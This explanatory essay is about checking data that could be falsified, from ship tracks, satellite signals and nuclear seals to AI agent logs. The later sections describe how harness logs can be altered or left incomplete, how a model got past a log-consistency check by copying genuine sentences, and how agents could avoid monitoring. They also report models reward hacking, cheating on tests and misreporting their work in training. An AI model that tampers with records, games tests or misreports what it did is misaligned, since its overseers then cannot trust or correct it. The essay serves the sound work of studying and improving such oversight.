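Anyone who made an accusation on the strength of one alarm would be wrong about eleven times out of twelve.

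A test that caught every false report would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 9%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the test flagged 0.1% of true reports instead of 1%, nearly half of its alarms would be real.

Another way to cut false alarms is to run a second, different test on the flagged reports. If it has the same error rates as the first test and its mistakes are unrelated, it keeps 81 of the 90 false reports and only about 10 of the 999 true ones. This makes 89% of the remaining alarms real, but it misses nine more falsifications. Ship analysts do roughly this when they use a cheap test to choose which tracks to compare with satellite images.

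The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common false reports are where the analyst looks. If half of all reports were false, as may have been the case at one Iraqi port, about 99% of the original test's alarms would be real.

### Sensors with a shared weakness

Two tests are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons, and the same is true of sensors. If an attacker can fool each of three sensors one time in ten, independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But suppose they also share a weakness, such as a common power supply or clock, which the attacker can exploit one time in twenty. The chance that all three fail is then

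$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 0.051,$$

or about 5%, some fifty times higher. Adding a fourth sensor with the same weakness would reduce this only from 5.1% to 5.0%. Halving the shared weakness would cut it to 2.6%.

Data sources that seem separate can share weaknesses that are hard to see in advance. A phone can check its GPS position against nearby mobile base stations and databases of Wi-Fi networks. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025) reports that interference at Jammertest 2024, an outdoor trial in Norway, affected the satellite receivers, the timing of the base stations and the crowd-sourced location databases. Base stations often take their time from navigation satellites, and phones with false positions may have contributed to the databases, so neither source was fully independent of GPS.

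People who check each other's work can share a weakness too. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in a textbook on security, describes how US Air Force crews mistakenly loaded six missiles carrying live nuclear warheads onto a plane in 2007. Five checks should have prevented it. If the checks were independent and each missed one error in ten, all five would miss the same error one time in 100,000. But the handlers used an out-of-date schedule. The ground crew moved the missiles without waiting for the inspection, and didn't look through the windows that showed whether the warheads were real. The control centre didn't check the identification numbers, and the navigator didn't look at the wing with the live missiles. The warheads were missing for 36 hours. The chapter attributes the failures to people relying on others and slacking off, so each extra check can make the others less careful.

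### Galileo's signed messages

Signing removes one way of falsifying data. Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, has offered signed navigation messages since 24 July 2025 through a free service called OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication). The messages contain the satellite's orbit and clock data, which a receiver needs to calculate its position.

The method is described in EUSPA's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* (2021), from the EU's space programme agency. A satellite sends a message $m$, followed by a tag, a short code computed from the message and a secret key $K_i$:

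$$\text{tag} = f(K_i, m).$$

Galileo later broadcasts the key, which the receiver uses to compute a tag for the message it received. The receiver then checks that this tag matches the one Galileo sent earlier. Nobody outside Galileo had the key when the earlier tag arrived, so a match shows that the message came from Galileo and that nobody changed it on the way.

The receiver also has to check that the key is genuine. The keys form a chain in which, roughly,

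$$K_{i-1} = \text{hash}(K_i).$$

The receiver can check a new key by hashing it and comparing the result with the previous key. An attacker can't work out the next key from the previous one, because that would require reversing the hash. The chain starts from a root key with an ordinary digital signature. The receiver checks that signature with a public key, which the manufacturer usually installs.

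This protection fails if the receiver accepts a tag after its key has become public, because anyone could then forge the tag. The receiver therefore needs another source of approximate time, such as an internal clock. The required accuracy ranges from 18 seconds to five minutes, depending on the mode.

An attacker who guessed a tag at random would succeed about once in 1.1 trillion tries, because receivers verify 40 bits of tag for each set of data (Simon, 2026, *OSNMA definition, status and future developments*). Receivers hold no secret keys, so someone who steals a receiver and takes it apart still can't forge messages. The main drawback is that a receiver has to wait from one to a few minutes to learn whether a message was genuine.

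### What the signed messages do not stop

The signed message gives the satellite's position, but the receiver works out its distance from the satellite by timing the signal's arrival, which isn't signed. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing, aka Galileo's Authentication Algorithm Part 3* explains that someone can therefore record genuine signals in one place and rebroadcast them in another. The receiver then calculates the wrong position from authentic messages.

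Fernandez Hernandez (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA*, acknowledges that a position computed from authentic data can still be false. He adds that unpredictable bits in the signed messages make replay more difficult, and that a receiver that also uses other checks is very hard to spoof. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) does not guarantee the position a receiver computes. It also rules out uses where human safety is at stake, unless certified or legally approved systems back up the service.

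The service doesn't stop jamming either. A receiver that rejects false messages may have no position left, so a spoofer can still act as a jammer. This is better than accepting a false position, since a crew that has lost its position usually knows it.

Galileo's signed messages also cannot prevent data from being falsified after it leaves the receiver. A crew can enter an invented position into its AIS transmitter even with an authenticated receiver on the bridge, so signing would not have stopped a tanker like the Skipper from hiding its voyages.

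The signatures do work against the attack they were designed for. The European Space Agency's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that receivers in field tests could tell genuine messages from maliciously altered ones, though it gives no success rate.

The first large use of the signed messages is in lorries. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), all lorries and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a tachograph that supports them. Tachographs record driving and rest times. The extra protection makes sense there because a driver who wants to hide an overlong shift has a motive to falsify the data and room in the cab for a spoofer. Ships will probably take longer to benefit, since many have old receivers.

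The next step is to authenticate the ranging signal, which the receiver uses to measure distance. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) reports that internal testing of a service that does this began in December 2025. In July 2026 the centre still listed the service as a future addition. Galileo also plans to broadcast authentication data for messages from the American GPS satellites.

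### Nuclear inspectors and their cameras

Nuclear inspectors have to rely on instruments in buildings that belong to the state they are inspecting. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. In about 2016 it had more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities worldwide.

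A seal on a container or camera should show whether someone has opened it, though it can't keep anyone out. IranWire describes seals used on the memory compartments of cameras in Iran. Each has a serial number on the outside and unique markings on the inside that change if someone tampers with the seal. Inspectors have a record of the markings, and staff at the agency's headquarters later examine the seals.

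*Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, by Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues, describes cameras that sign their pictures close to the image sensor, inside an enclosure designed to reveal tampering. An inspector can then verify which camera took a picture and that nobody has altered it. But if someone puts a photograph of the room in front of the lens, the camera will sign a picture of the photograph.

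A signature proves which device produced the data, but not that nobody tampered with the scene in front of the device. Hash chains over AI agents' logs have the same limit.

Inspectors can reduce this risk by placing cameras so that each one is in view of another. A clock on the wall is less useful, because its owner can set it to any time. Baldwin and colleagues suggest shining small spots of light into the room, varying their colour and timing at random, and checking that each picture shows the right ones. This should expose a recording for the same reason as adding secret random changes to an industrial plant's commands. A photograph in front of the lens would be harder to detect, since the spots might show up on it too, but shadows and reflections from real objects could help reveal it. The team's mock-up showed that a blue spot was visible on a toolbox in a bright room, but it didn't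 test the method against someone trying to cheat.

The agency therefore still sends inspectors, who can look behind the camera and check the seals in person. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. A plant can easily prepare for a visit on a known date, and the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) calls for better ways of randomising the agency's checks.

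All these measures depend on the host's cooperation. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that without declarations, reports and access it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. The agency stopped all its on-site checks in Iran in February because of the war. By early June it had managed one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant, according to the head of the IAEA (2026). Signatures and seals can't replace the missing checks, although the gap doesn't show that Iran diverted anything.

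### Simmons's problem

The host has reason to be suspicious too, because a sealed foreign instrument on its territory might be used for spying. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories in the US spent years on this problem, which first arose in plans to use seismic sensors to verify a ban on nuclear tests. The inspector needs data that the host can't forge, and the host needs to know that nothing else is being sent. Ordinary encryption would satisfy the inspector but prevent the host from checking what was sent, while plain readings would let the host check the data but also forge it.

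Protecting the sensors themselves from tampering was the easier part. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a design in which engineers put the sensors in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. A seismometer would detect any attempt to dig it out.

For the data, Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes a system with two keys. The sensor encrypts each reading with a secret key, and the host gets a second key that can decrypt messages but not create them. The host reads every message before passing it on, so it can check the contents but can't write its own. In one example, a 48-bit reading has 16 zeros added before encryption. If the host makes up an encrypted message, it will decrypt to something random, which ends in 16 zeros only once in

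$$2^{16} = 65{,}536$$

tries.

Simmons then found a flaw that could let the sensor send the inspector hidden information. If two different encrypted messages decrypt to the same reading, the host sees the expected reading either way, but the sensor's choice between them can tell the inspector one extra bit, such as yes or no. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. Some digital signature schemes have so many valid signatures for each message that they can hide as much information as they openly send.

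*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a case where this could have exposed US missiles to attack. In 1978 the US was considering a scheme to let the Soviet Union verify how many of 1,000 silos held missiles without learning which ones. There would have been 100 missiles, and a sensor in each silo would have sent a single signed bit for full or empty. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify the silo, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and the Soviet Union could then have aimed at the full ones.

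The US never used the scheme, and some of the history is uncertain. A 2018 blog post, *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol*, mentions a reader who doubts Simmons's account of the background. It also reports that the National Security Agency thought the trick would work in theory but be easy to prevent in practice.

One way to stop a signer from hiding information in a signature is to use a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, so the signer has no choice of signatures to encode it with. The two sides also have to trust the equipment. One side can build several devices and let the host take some apart. If one in ten is rigged and the host picks nine at random to dismantle, the rigged one escapes inspection only one time in ten. For the seismic sensors, the device would create its own keys after both sides had sealed it. Otherwise a country could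 disown an embarrassing reading by claiming that a defector had stolen the key and forged the reading.

By 1988 Simmons considered the problem solved. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes a chain of two or more authentication systems in which each party has to trust only the part it supplied, and nobody can forge data undetected unless all the parties collude. But the solution assumes that any cheating involves the data themselves, such as forging or resending a message. To guard against someone falsifying what the sensor measures, the inspector still depends on the concrete and surprise visits.

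### Why known cases can't give a success rate

Most known falsifications are known because somebody exposed them. If $n$ cases have come to light and a share $q$ of all falsifications does so, the true number is

$$N = \frac{n}{q}.$$

Twenty known cases could mean 25 falsifications if investigators expose 80% of them, or 2,000 if they expose 1%. Investigators cannot work out that percentage from the known cases alone. EUSPA suggests that GPS spoofing is reported less often than jamming partly because victims either fail to notice successful attacks or keep quiet about them for security reasons.

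Known cases are probably also clumsier, bigger and longer-running than average, and more common where satellites, courts and journalists are watching. Independent records feature in so many of them partly because investigators use such records. War is an exception, because the side that deploys decoys has a reason to publicise its successes and to claim ones that never happened.

One way to get a lower bound is to search a whole area for a set period and count only confirmed or at least well-supported cases, as the Georgia Tech team did for GPS interference. A raw count of alarms doesn't give a lower bound because it can exceed the number of false reports. In the example of 100,000 reports, the test raised 1,089 alarms when only 100 reports were false.

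Random inspections give a lower bound on how common cheating is in a whole population. The British inspectors found 293 cheat devices in checks of 3,735 lorries. If they picked those lorries at random, we can be about 95% confident that at least 7% of all lorries had a device. The true share could be higher, because the inspectors may have missed some.

It is also possible to estimate how many cases investigators have missed, by comparing two separate searches. Suppose satellite images expose 60 false ship tracks and port records expose 50, with 30 tracks on both lists. The port records contain 30 of the 60 tracks that the satellites found, so they seem to catch about half of all false tracks, which gives a total of

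$$\frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100.$$

The two searches together found 80, so about 20 were missed. If clumsy fakes are easier to find by either method, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The estimate can then be a rough lower bound, provided the tracks on both lists really are false.

An upper bound is much harder to get. If inspectors find nothing in 300 random inspections, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, but only for kinds of falsification they would have recognised.

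## Who writes the logs that AI oversight depends on, and can anyone check them?

Most of what people know about an AI agent's work comes from a log written by the agent's own software. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model only produces text. A program called the harness reads each reply, runs any tool it specifies, sends back the result and usually writes the log. Anyone who reviews the run later depends on that log, much as ship trackers depend on what a ship's own transmitter broadcasts.

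### What the logs contain

In the table, the operator is the firm or person running the agent.

| Record | Who usually writes it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and the model's replies | The harness; the model's provider may keep a copy | The operator, and any program that can write to the log file |
| Tool calls and their results | The harness | The same |
| The model's written reasoning | The model; the harness stores it | The same, and the model chooses what to write |
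| Files, programs and network connections | The operating system, if someone has set up monitoring | Whoever administers the machine |
| Human approvals | The agent's own interface, or a separate permission server | The operator, unless someone else runs the server |
| Effects elsewhere, such as a delivered email | The outside system | That system's owner |

A model's written reasoning can be very informative, but it comes from the party being monitored. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, warn that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so they want the harness's code to write every log entry. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, leave reasoning out of their logging system, mostly for practical reasons: its form varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and providers may forbid customers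 to log it.

Many agents keep their log in an ordinary file. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) managed to tamper with the log files of three of the four popular agents they tested.

Even an unaltered log may lack the entries an investigator needs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the recorded runs published with three agent-security benchmarks rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Nobody can check a rule such as "no deletion without prior approval" against records like these. These were research runs, and commercial logs may be more complete.

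*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a gap in a log can mislead. An agent reads customer records and then sends an email, and the log shows both actions. It omits that a policy check blocked the first version of the email, that the agent tried again with different wording, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor can't tell from this log whether the agent did its job or got around the check.

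Long tasks can leave another gap in the log. When a conversation grows too long for the model to read at once, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which such summaries kept, on average, only 17% of the restrictions users had set. If a summary drops a restriction, and the log contains the user's original instruction but not the summary, the model will seem to have ignored a restriction that was no longer in its input.

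### The Hearsay study

In September 2026, *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone who was not present at a run could check the harness's record of it. The study used five harnesses (three consumer products and two research tools) on 14 programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real software incidents, and six came from a standard set of coding problems. With models from three companies, there were 364 runs, each lasting at most seven minutes.

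The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that kept its own ledger outside the harness's control. The ledger recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, every program started, and every file changed.

Three AI models and a panel of volunteers then read the harnesses' records. They had to work out what the agent did, what fault it was trying to fix and whether anyone had altered the record. For the last question, the team made copies of records, each with one message removed, changed or fabricated.

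The team also examined sixteen agent frameworks, including these five harnesses, and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had a log that allowed additions but no deletions, but the framework itself wrote it. The other thirteen had no such log. An AI model did this part of the audit by reading the source code and quoting the relevant lines, and a model from another company also found no independently checkable record. Human annotators checked other parts of the audit but not this one.

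The team then added a hash chain to one harness, aider, and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records still passed the hash chain's verification. This is what Schneier and Kelsey's warning about machines under an intruder's control predicts, since the chain protects whatever the harness writes.

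Readers did better on some questions than others. With the record in hand, the models correctly named the fault in 74 to 91% of the first 140 runs, against 17% or less when they saw only the final code. But all three overestimated how much of their evidence rested on anything besides the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. They were also poor at noticing alterations:

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
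|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Volunteers (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most altered records, but only because it flagged so many records overall, including two in five of the clean ones. Claude was the best at distinguishing altered records from clean ones, but it still missed half of the altered ones. If only one record in 100 had been altered, about 9% of Claude's flags would be correct.

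Stronger models may do better, but probably not at finding cleanly removed messages. When the team asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of the 13 faithful ones, which is little difference. DeepSeek rejected more faithful records than incomplete ones. Invented sentences were much easier to find, and Claude flagged all 14.

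### Comparing the record with the ledger

A program can compare the two accounts without judging whether either is plausible. It looks for messages that appear in only the ledger or only the record. Ship analysts do the same with radar images and AIS messages to find silent ships and false tracks.

In the fairest test, the team fixed all the rules before the runs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or changed messages flagged none of the 84 clean records. We can therefore be about 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate for records like these is below 3.5%. The check for missing messages correctly reported gaps in 15 of the 84, where a harness had left out tool calls.

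In an earlier test, the program caught 109 of 115 alterations. Its false-alarm rate is harder to interpret because it depends on a list of exemptions for text that legitimately comes from the harness. With the exemptions named in advance, the program flagged 37 of 115 clean records. After the team extended the list, that number fell to one.

The team also gave a model the rules and asked it to invent messages that would get past them. None of the 65 attempts with new text worked, but copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record worked all 35 times, because the program checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence. The team then changed one line so that each ledger entry could be matched to only one entry in the record, and all 50 attempts in the next round failed.

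A harness could also deceive the model itself. In 14 runs, the team altered test results before either the model or the record received them, so that a failed test appeared as a pass. The ledger's copy of the conversation then contained the same false result as the record. But the ledger also held the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes and that shows whether it succeeded. This exposed the lie in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. (Models that alter tests themselves are a separate problem.)

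An operator who controls the ledger could falsify it too. To check for this, the team retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly.

### How often are real records wrong?

The 64 of 66 figure doesn't measure how often people falsify agent records in practice, because the researchers made the alterations themselves. They refined the alterations over five rounds, until a strong model could not tell which copy was altered when shown both, so readers might catch more changes made by someone careless. The tasks were short and all involved programming, so the results may not apply to an agent that runs for days and sends emails.

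The study found one fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It also failed to record calls it rejected for other reasons. With the third company's model, the unmodified harness omitted tool calls from its record in 19 of 28 runs, and the records still looked complete.

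The team compared 365 unaltered records with the ledger and found that 33 of them, about 9%, would have misled a reader. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent, so 9% is a poor estimate for harnesses in general. There is no sign that anyone meant to hide anything. But a call that the harness rejected may be the most important entry for an investigator who wants to know whether the agent tried something forbidden.

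### Tamper-evident logs can still be incomplete

Hash chains solve part of the problem by making tampering detectable. After an accident, for example, an operator may want to delete the log entry that shows who approved a dangerous command. In tests on simulated agent runs, Bindschaedler and colleagues' hash-chained log exposed every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, with no false alarms. The log includes what the model proposed, whether a person approved it, what ran and what changed.

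This adds only about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, or about half a second and 5 megabytes for 10,000 actions. The system also regularly publishes a fingerprint of the latest entries on a public blockchain, at $2.30 per 100,000 events, to expose an operator who recomputes the whole chain. If anyone changes those entries later, they will no longer match the published fingerprint. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not try to guarantee completeness.

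*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., October 2026) proves that signatures cannot establish that a log is complete. Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries, and completeness means that every event has an entry. Suppose an agent sends two emails, both approved, and its log lists both. Now suppose it also sends a third that nobody approved, and the log leaves it out. The log and its signatures are identical in both cases, so anyone who has only the log must reach the same verdict. But the claim "a person approved every email" is true in the first case and false in the second, so the only verdict that can't be wrong is "undecidable".

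The proof assumes that the people being audited may omit actions from the log but never invent them. This is optimistic, because Hearsay easily made a harness do both. If the people being audited could also invent entries, a clean log would be even weaker evidence of good conduct.

Zhao and colleagues use a made-up teaching example in which a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm says that a person approves every external email. Before anyone can check this, the firm has to say what counts as approval, which emails it means and which records would settle the matter. The claim becomes that before each email with an attachment was sent outside the firm in March, a signed-in person had approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment.

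Three logs bear on this. The agent writes one, a permission server writes another, and the mail gateway, which every outgoing email has to pass through, writes the third. The verdict depends on what they contain:

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable, since settings don't show what the agent sent |
| All three logs agree on an email | That email met the rule |
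| The gateway delivered an email and the agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no permission for it | The email broke the rule, so the claim is false |
| No surviving record shows a permission, but part of the server's log is lost | Undecidable for that email |
| The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four | Undecidable for the fourth, since a person may have used the same account |

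The confirmation in the chat window, which many operators would cite as approval, shows only that the agent's own interface recorded a click under someone's account. Even a proper permission doesn't show whether the person read the email.

One bad email would disprove the firm's claim, but proving the claim takes evidence that there were no others. That evidence has to come from something like the gateway, which can provide it only if every email had to pass through it. An operator that promises "complete and tamper-proof" logs should therefore be able to name a record that the agent doesn't write.

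### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used in areas such as hiring and policing. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These include when each use started and ended and who verified the results.

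Under an amendment published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Providers must also keep any logs they control for at least six months, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 19*. Six months may be too short for some purposes, since several of the frauds described earlier ran for years before anyone stopped them.

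The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* guide notes that the Act does not specify what data to record. Article 12 also doesn't specify who should write the log, what format it should take, or how to protect it from tampering. SWE-agent's incomplete records might well satisfy the article, as might a signed log with the worst entry missing. European and international standards on logging could fill some of these gaps, but Zhao and colleagues report that the standards were still awaiting final approval in September 2026.

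The duty depends on what a system is used for, so many agents will fall outside it. A coding agent like those in the Hearsay study, for example, would not normally count as high-risk.

The same amendment lets the EU's AI Office enter a company's premises, copy its records and order it to keep data, for the systems the Office supervises. The Office can also fine a company that supplies misleading information. These powers give companies a reason not to lie about their logs, but they can't recover an event that the harness never recorded.

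### Why an agent is easier to monitor than a ship

A tanker can sail for days between satellite passes, nobody can repeat its voyage, and no coastguard can force every ship through a single checkpoint. An AI agent, by contrast, runs on computers that its operator owns or rents, so the operator can record every message to and from the model. The Hearsay study did this with about 230 lines of code, not counting short rules for each record format. For the 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, the team also closed off the network so that traffic could leave only through the ledger's recorder, and no other outside connection succeeded.

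The operator can also monitor the agent through the operating system. Pirch and colleagues attached a monitor to the core of the operating system, where it recorded events such as file changes and network traffic, regardless of what the agent's own log contained. They extended it to every program the agent started, because an agent could otherwise avoid monitoring by handing work to another program.

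Pirch and colleagues could also repeat their tests, because they restored each agent's virtual machine to the same saved state before every attempt. This is an advantage over rain gauges and ships, but a model may still answer the same question differently the next time, so they allowed each attack three tries. An investigator can also feed the model's saved replies back in and check whether the tools produce the recorded results, at least for work that stayed on the machine.

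Checking actions as they happen also takes little time. Nian and colleagues report that intercepting each action before it runs and keeping a tamper-evident record of it adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds. That comes to about 83 seconds for 10,000 actions, which would hardly matter in a job lasting several hours.

### Limits of digital monitoring

Storage is a bigger burden than time. The Hearsay ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, although the team says 1.08 times would have been enough. Some checks also need a second AI model, for example to judge whether a summary kept the user's restrictions. Each of these checks adds a model call, and the second model may itself follow instructions hidden in the text it reads.

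Full logs are also a privacy risk, because an agent that handles someone's email will record other people's messages in its log. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so that an operator can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand and keep the rest encrypted. This protects those people's privacy, but the auditor has to know which entries to ask for. Article 19 of the EU AI Act also lets data protection law override the six-month minimum for keeping logs.

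A log of every message may still miss something that influences a model. To save work, the computer that runs the model can store intermediate results from text it has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which stored results from steps the harness had cancelled changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases. The cancelled text was no longer in the request, so no one could have explained the decision from a log of requests. Rebuilding the stored results fixed the problem every time.

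The operator's control ends where the agent acts on someone else's system. The operator's log can show that the agent asked a bank to make a payment and that the bank's computer replied "done", but only the bank's records show where the money went. Restoring a saved state also doesn't unsend an email. Shah and Kathrotia add that an attacker might steer an agent to a channel the harness doesn't log, and they list this among the problems their design leaves unsolved.

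Outsiders can also plant false entries in the telemetry that an AI reads when it looks after a computer network. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) discusses this risk. If it happens, an accurate log may show the AI responding sensibly to events that never happened.

Most of the advantages help the operator check the AI. A regulator has a harder time checking the operator, who may control the harness, the ledger and the machine they run on. In the Hearsay study, the provider's copies of the 708 calls were a check on the operator because a different company held them. When an AI company runs its own model as an agent internally, it is both provider and operator, so that check is lost.

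## Have AI systems falsified the measurements used to judge them?

Yes, developers and outside testers have caught AI models writing programs that only appear to work, rerunning a program until it happened to record a good time, and describing test runs that never happened. Most documented cases come from training and testing, and clear-cut ones are rare in the latest models. It is harder to establish whether a model had information showing that its result was false. Researchers were working on that question before they had many real cases to study.

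### The diamond in the vault

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, published a thought experiment. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives a short version. Cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and an AI system predicts very well what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay there. But the AI would predict the same pictures whether the diamond was going to stay or someone was about to tamper with the cameras to make it appear to stay.

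The problem gets worse when a planning program uses these predictions to choose actions. The program picks the action with the best predicted camera images, while the owner cares about the true state of the vault. GreaterWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* quotes the original report's point that some actions lead to good pictures by tampering with the cameras.

To predict the pictures accurately, the AI probably has to work out whether anyone has altered the cameras. It would then contain the information the owner needs. Getting an AI to report such information is called eliciting latent knowledge.

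One could train the AI to answer the question "is the diamond there?" on cases that people can check. Unfortunately, two different rules would do equally well in this training:

$$\text{answer}_1 = s, \qquad \text{answer}_2 = m.$$

The first rule reports whether the diamond is there, and the second reports whether it appears to be. In cases simple enough to check, $s$ and $m$ agree, so both rules give the right answer. The rules differ only after successful tampering, when nobody has the right answers to train on.

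### Redwood Research's four datasets

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, turned the thought experiment into a test for detection methods. The paper uses "measurement tampering" to mean an AI system altering several measurements so that they falsely indicate success.

Each example in their datasets has a description of events and several yes-or-no measurements. The trusted examples are simple, and their measurements are always right. In the untrusted examples, the measurements are sometimes all yes when the true answer is no. A detector has to separate these fakes from real successes without access to the true answers for untrusted examples.

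| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | Does a short program leave a "diamond" in a list? | The list's shine, hardness and printed description | Four methods clearly beat the simple ones |
| Stories | Does an AI in a story really meet its profit target? | The bank's website, a call to the bank, the transactions | The best method beat the simple ones but was far from perfect |
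| Edited texts | Did a text meet the condition for three particular edits? | Positive emotions, predictions, a film reference | The best method beat the simple ones |
| Programs | Is a function correct? | Five to ten tests | No method beat the simple ones |

In one vault example, the program replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock and makes the list report a diamond's shine and description regardless of what the list contains. The untrusted training examples for the vault included 8,000 real successes and 2,000 fakes, so trusting three agreeing measurements would have been wrong one time in five.

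The fourth dataset is about ordinary mistakes. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first instead will pass the tests $1+1=2$ and $2+2=4$.

The most successful method used examples of failed tampering. If some measurements indicate that a diamond is present and others indicate that it isn't, something has probably interfered with them. The researchers started with a language model that had learned to predict the measurements. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numbers, to distinguish these contradictory examples from trusted ones. They then applied the probe to examples where every measurement indicated a diamond, hoping that the model would represent tampering similarly whether or not the tampering succeeded.

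A second method looked for successes that seemed unusual compared with trusted ones. A third removed the part of the model's activations that tracked whether all the measurements were positive, then trained a probe on what was left. The fourth, exclusion fine-tuning, trained the model to predict whether all the measurements would be positive, but left untrusted successes out of the training data.

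Roger and colleagues scored each method by

$$P(\text{a random real success ranks above a random fake}),$$

which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. On the vault, the contradiction probe scored 0.93, the search for unusual successes 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. With a suitable cut-off, the contradiction probe let through only 3.8% of fakes, or 76 out of 2,000, though it also rejected some real successes. The paper describes the vault results both as almost matching a probe trained on the true answers and as not coming close to it. Either way, the other datasets were harder. On the stories, some simple methods did worse than guessing.

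The researchers planted all the tampering themselves, so nothing in the datasets was trying to avoid detection. The best method relies on contradictions, which an AI that gained by passing the detector would be under pressure not to leave. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a companion post from the same team, adds that this approach can't distinguish an AI that tampers with a measurement from one that protects it against someone else's tampering.

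The general problem is still unsolved. Friedl and four co-authors (2026) defined it precisely, using diagrams that show which variables influence which. Much of the other progress has come from examining commercial models, which now produce false results that no one deliberately introduced.

### What developers found during training

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports what the company found while training Claude Mythos 5.1. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model with stricter safeguards.)

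An automated classifier compared the model's final account of its work with what it had actually done. It found a clear contradiction in 0.18% of episodes on tasks that earlier models had also attempted, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison. The true rates are probably higher, because Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases.

A second check used another Claude model to look for cheating, such as getting hold of reference solutions or hidden tests. It found that cheating had earned a reward in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's coding episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common, flagged in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes on the tasks that recent models shared, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. A model that copies a solution may describe its work truthfully, but its score is still a false measure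 of its ability.

The worst problem was in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. People reviewing early episodes noticed that some tasks rewarded the model for guessing a password it had not been given. Anthropic then checked every task of this kind and found that about half rewarded shortcuts or made them possible. The shortcuts seen in training included searching for answer files and tampering with the software around the task. In new tasks built to test whether the behavior had spread, Mythos 5.1 took shortcuts about 15% of the time. Anthropic had tested its training tasks beforehand, but partly with older models that were not capable enough to find the flaws.

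### False results in tests

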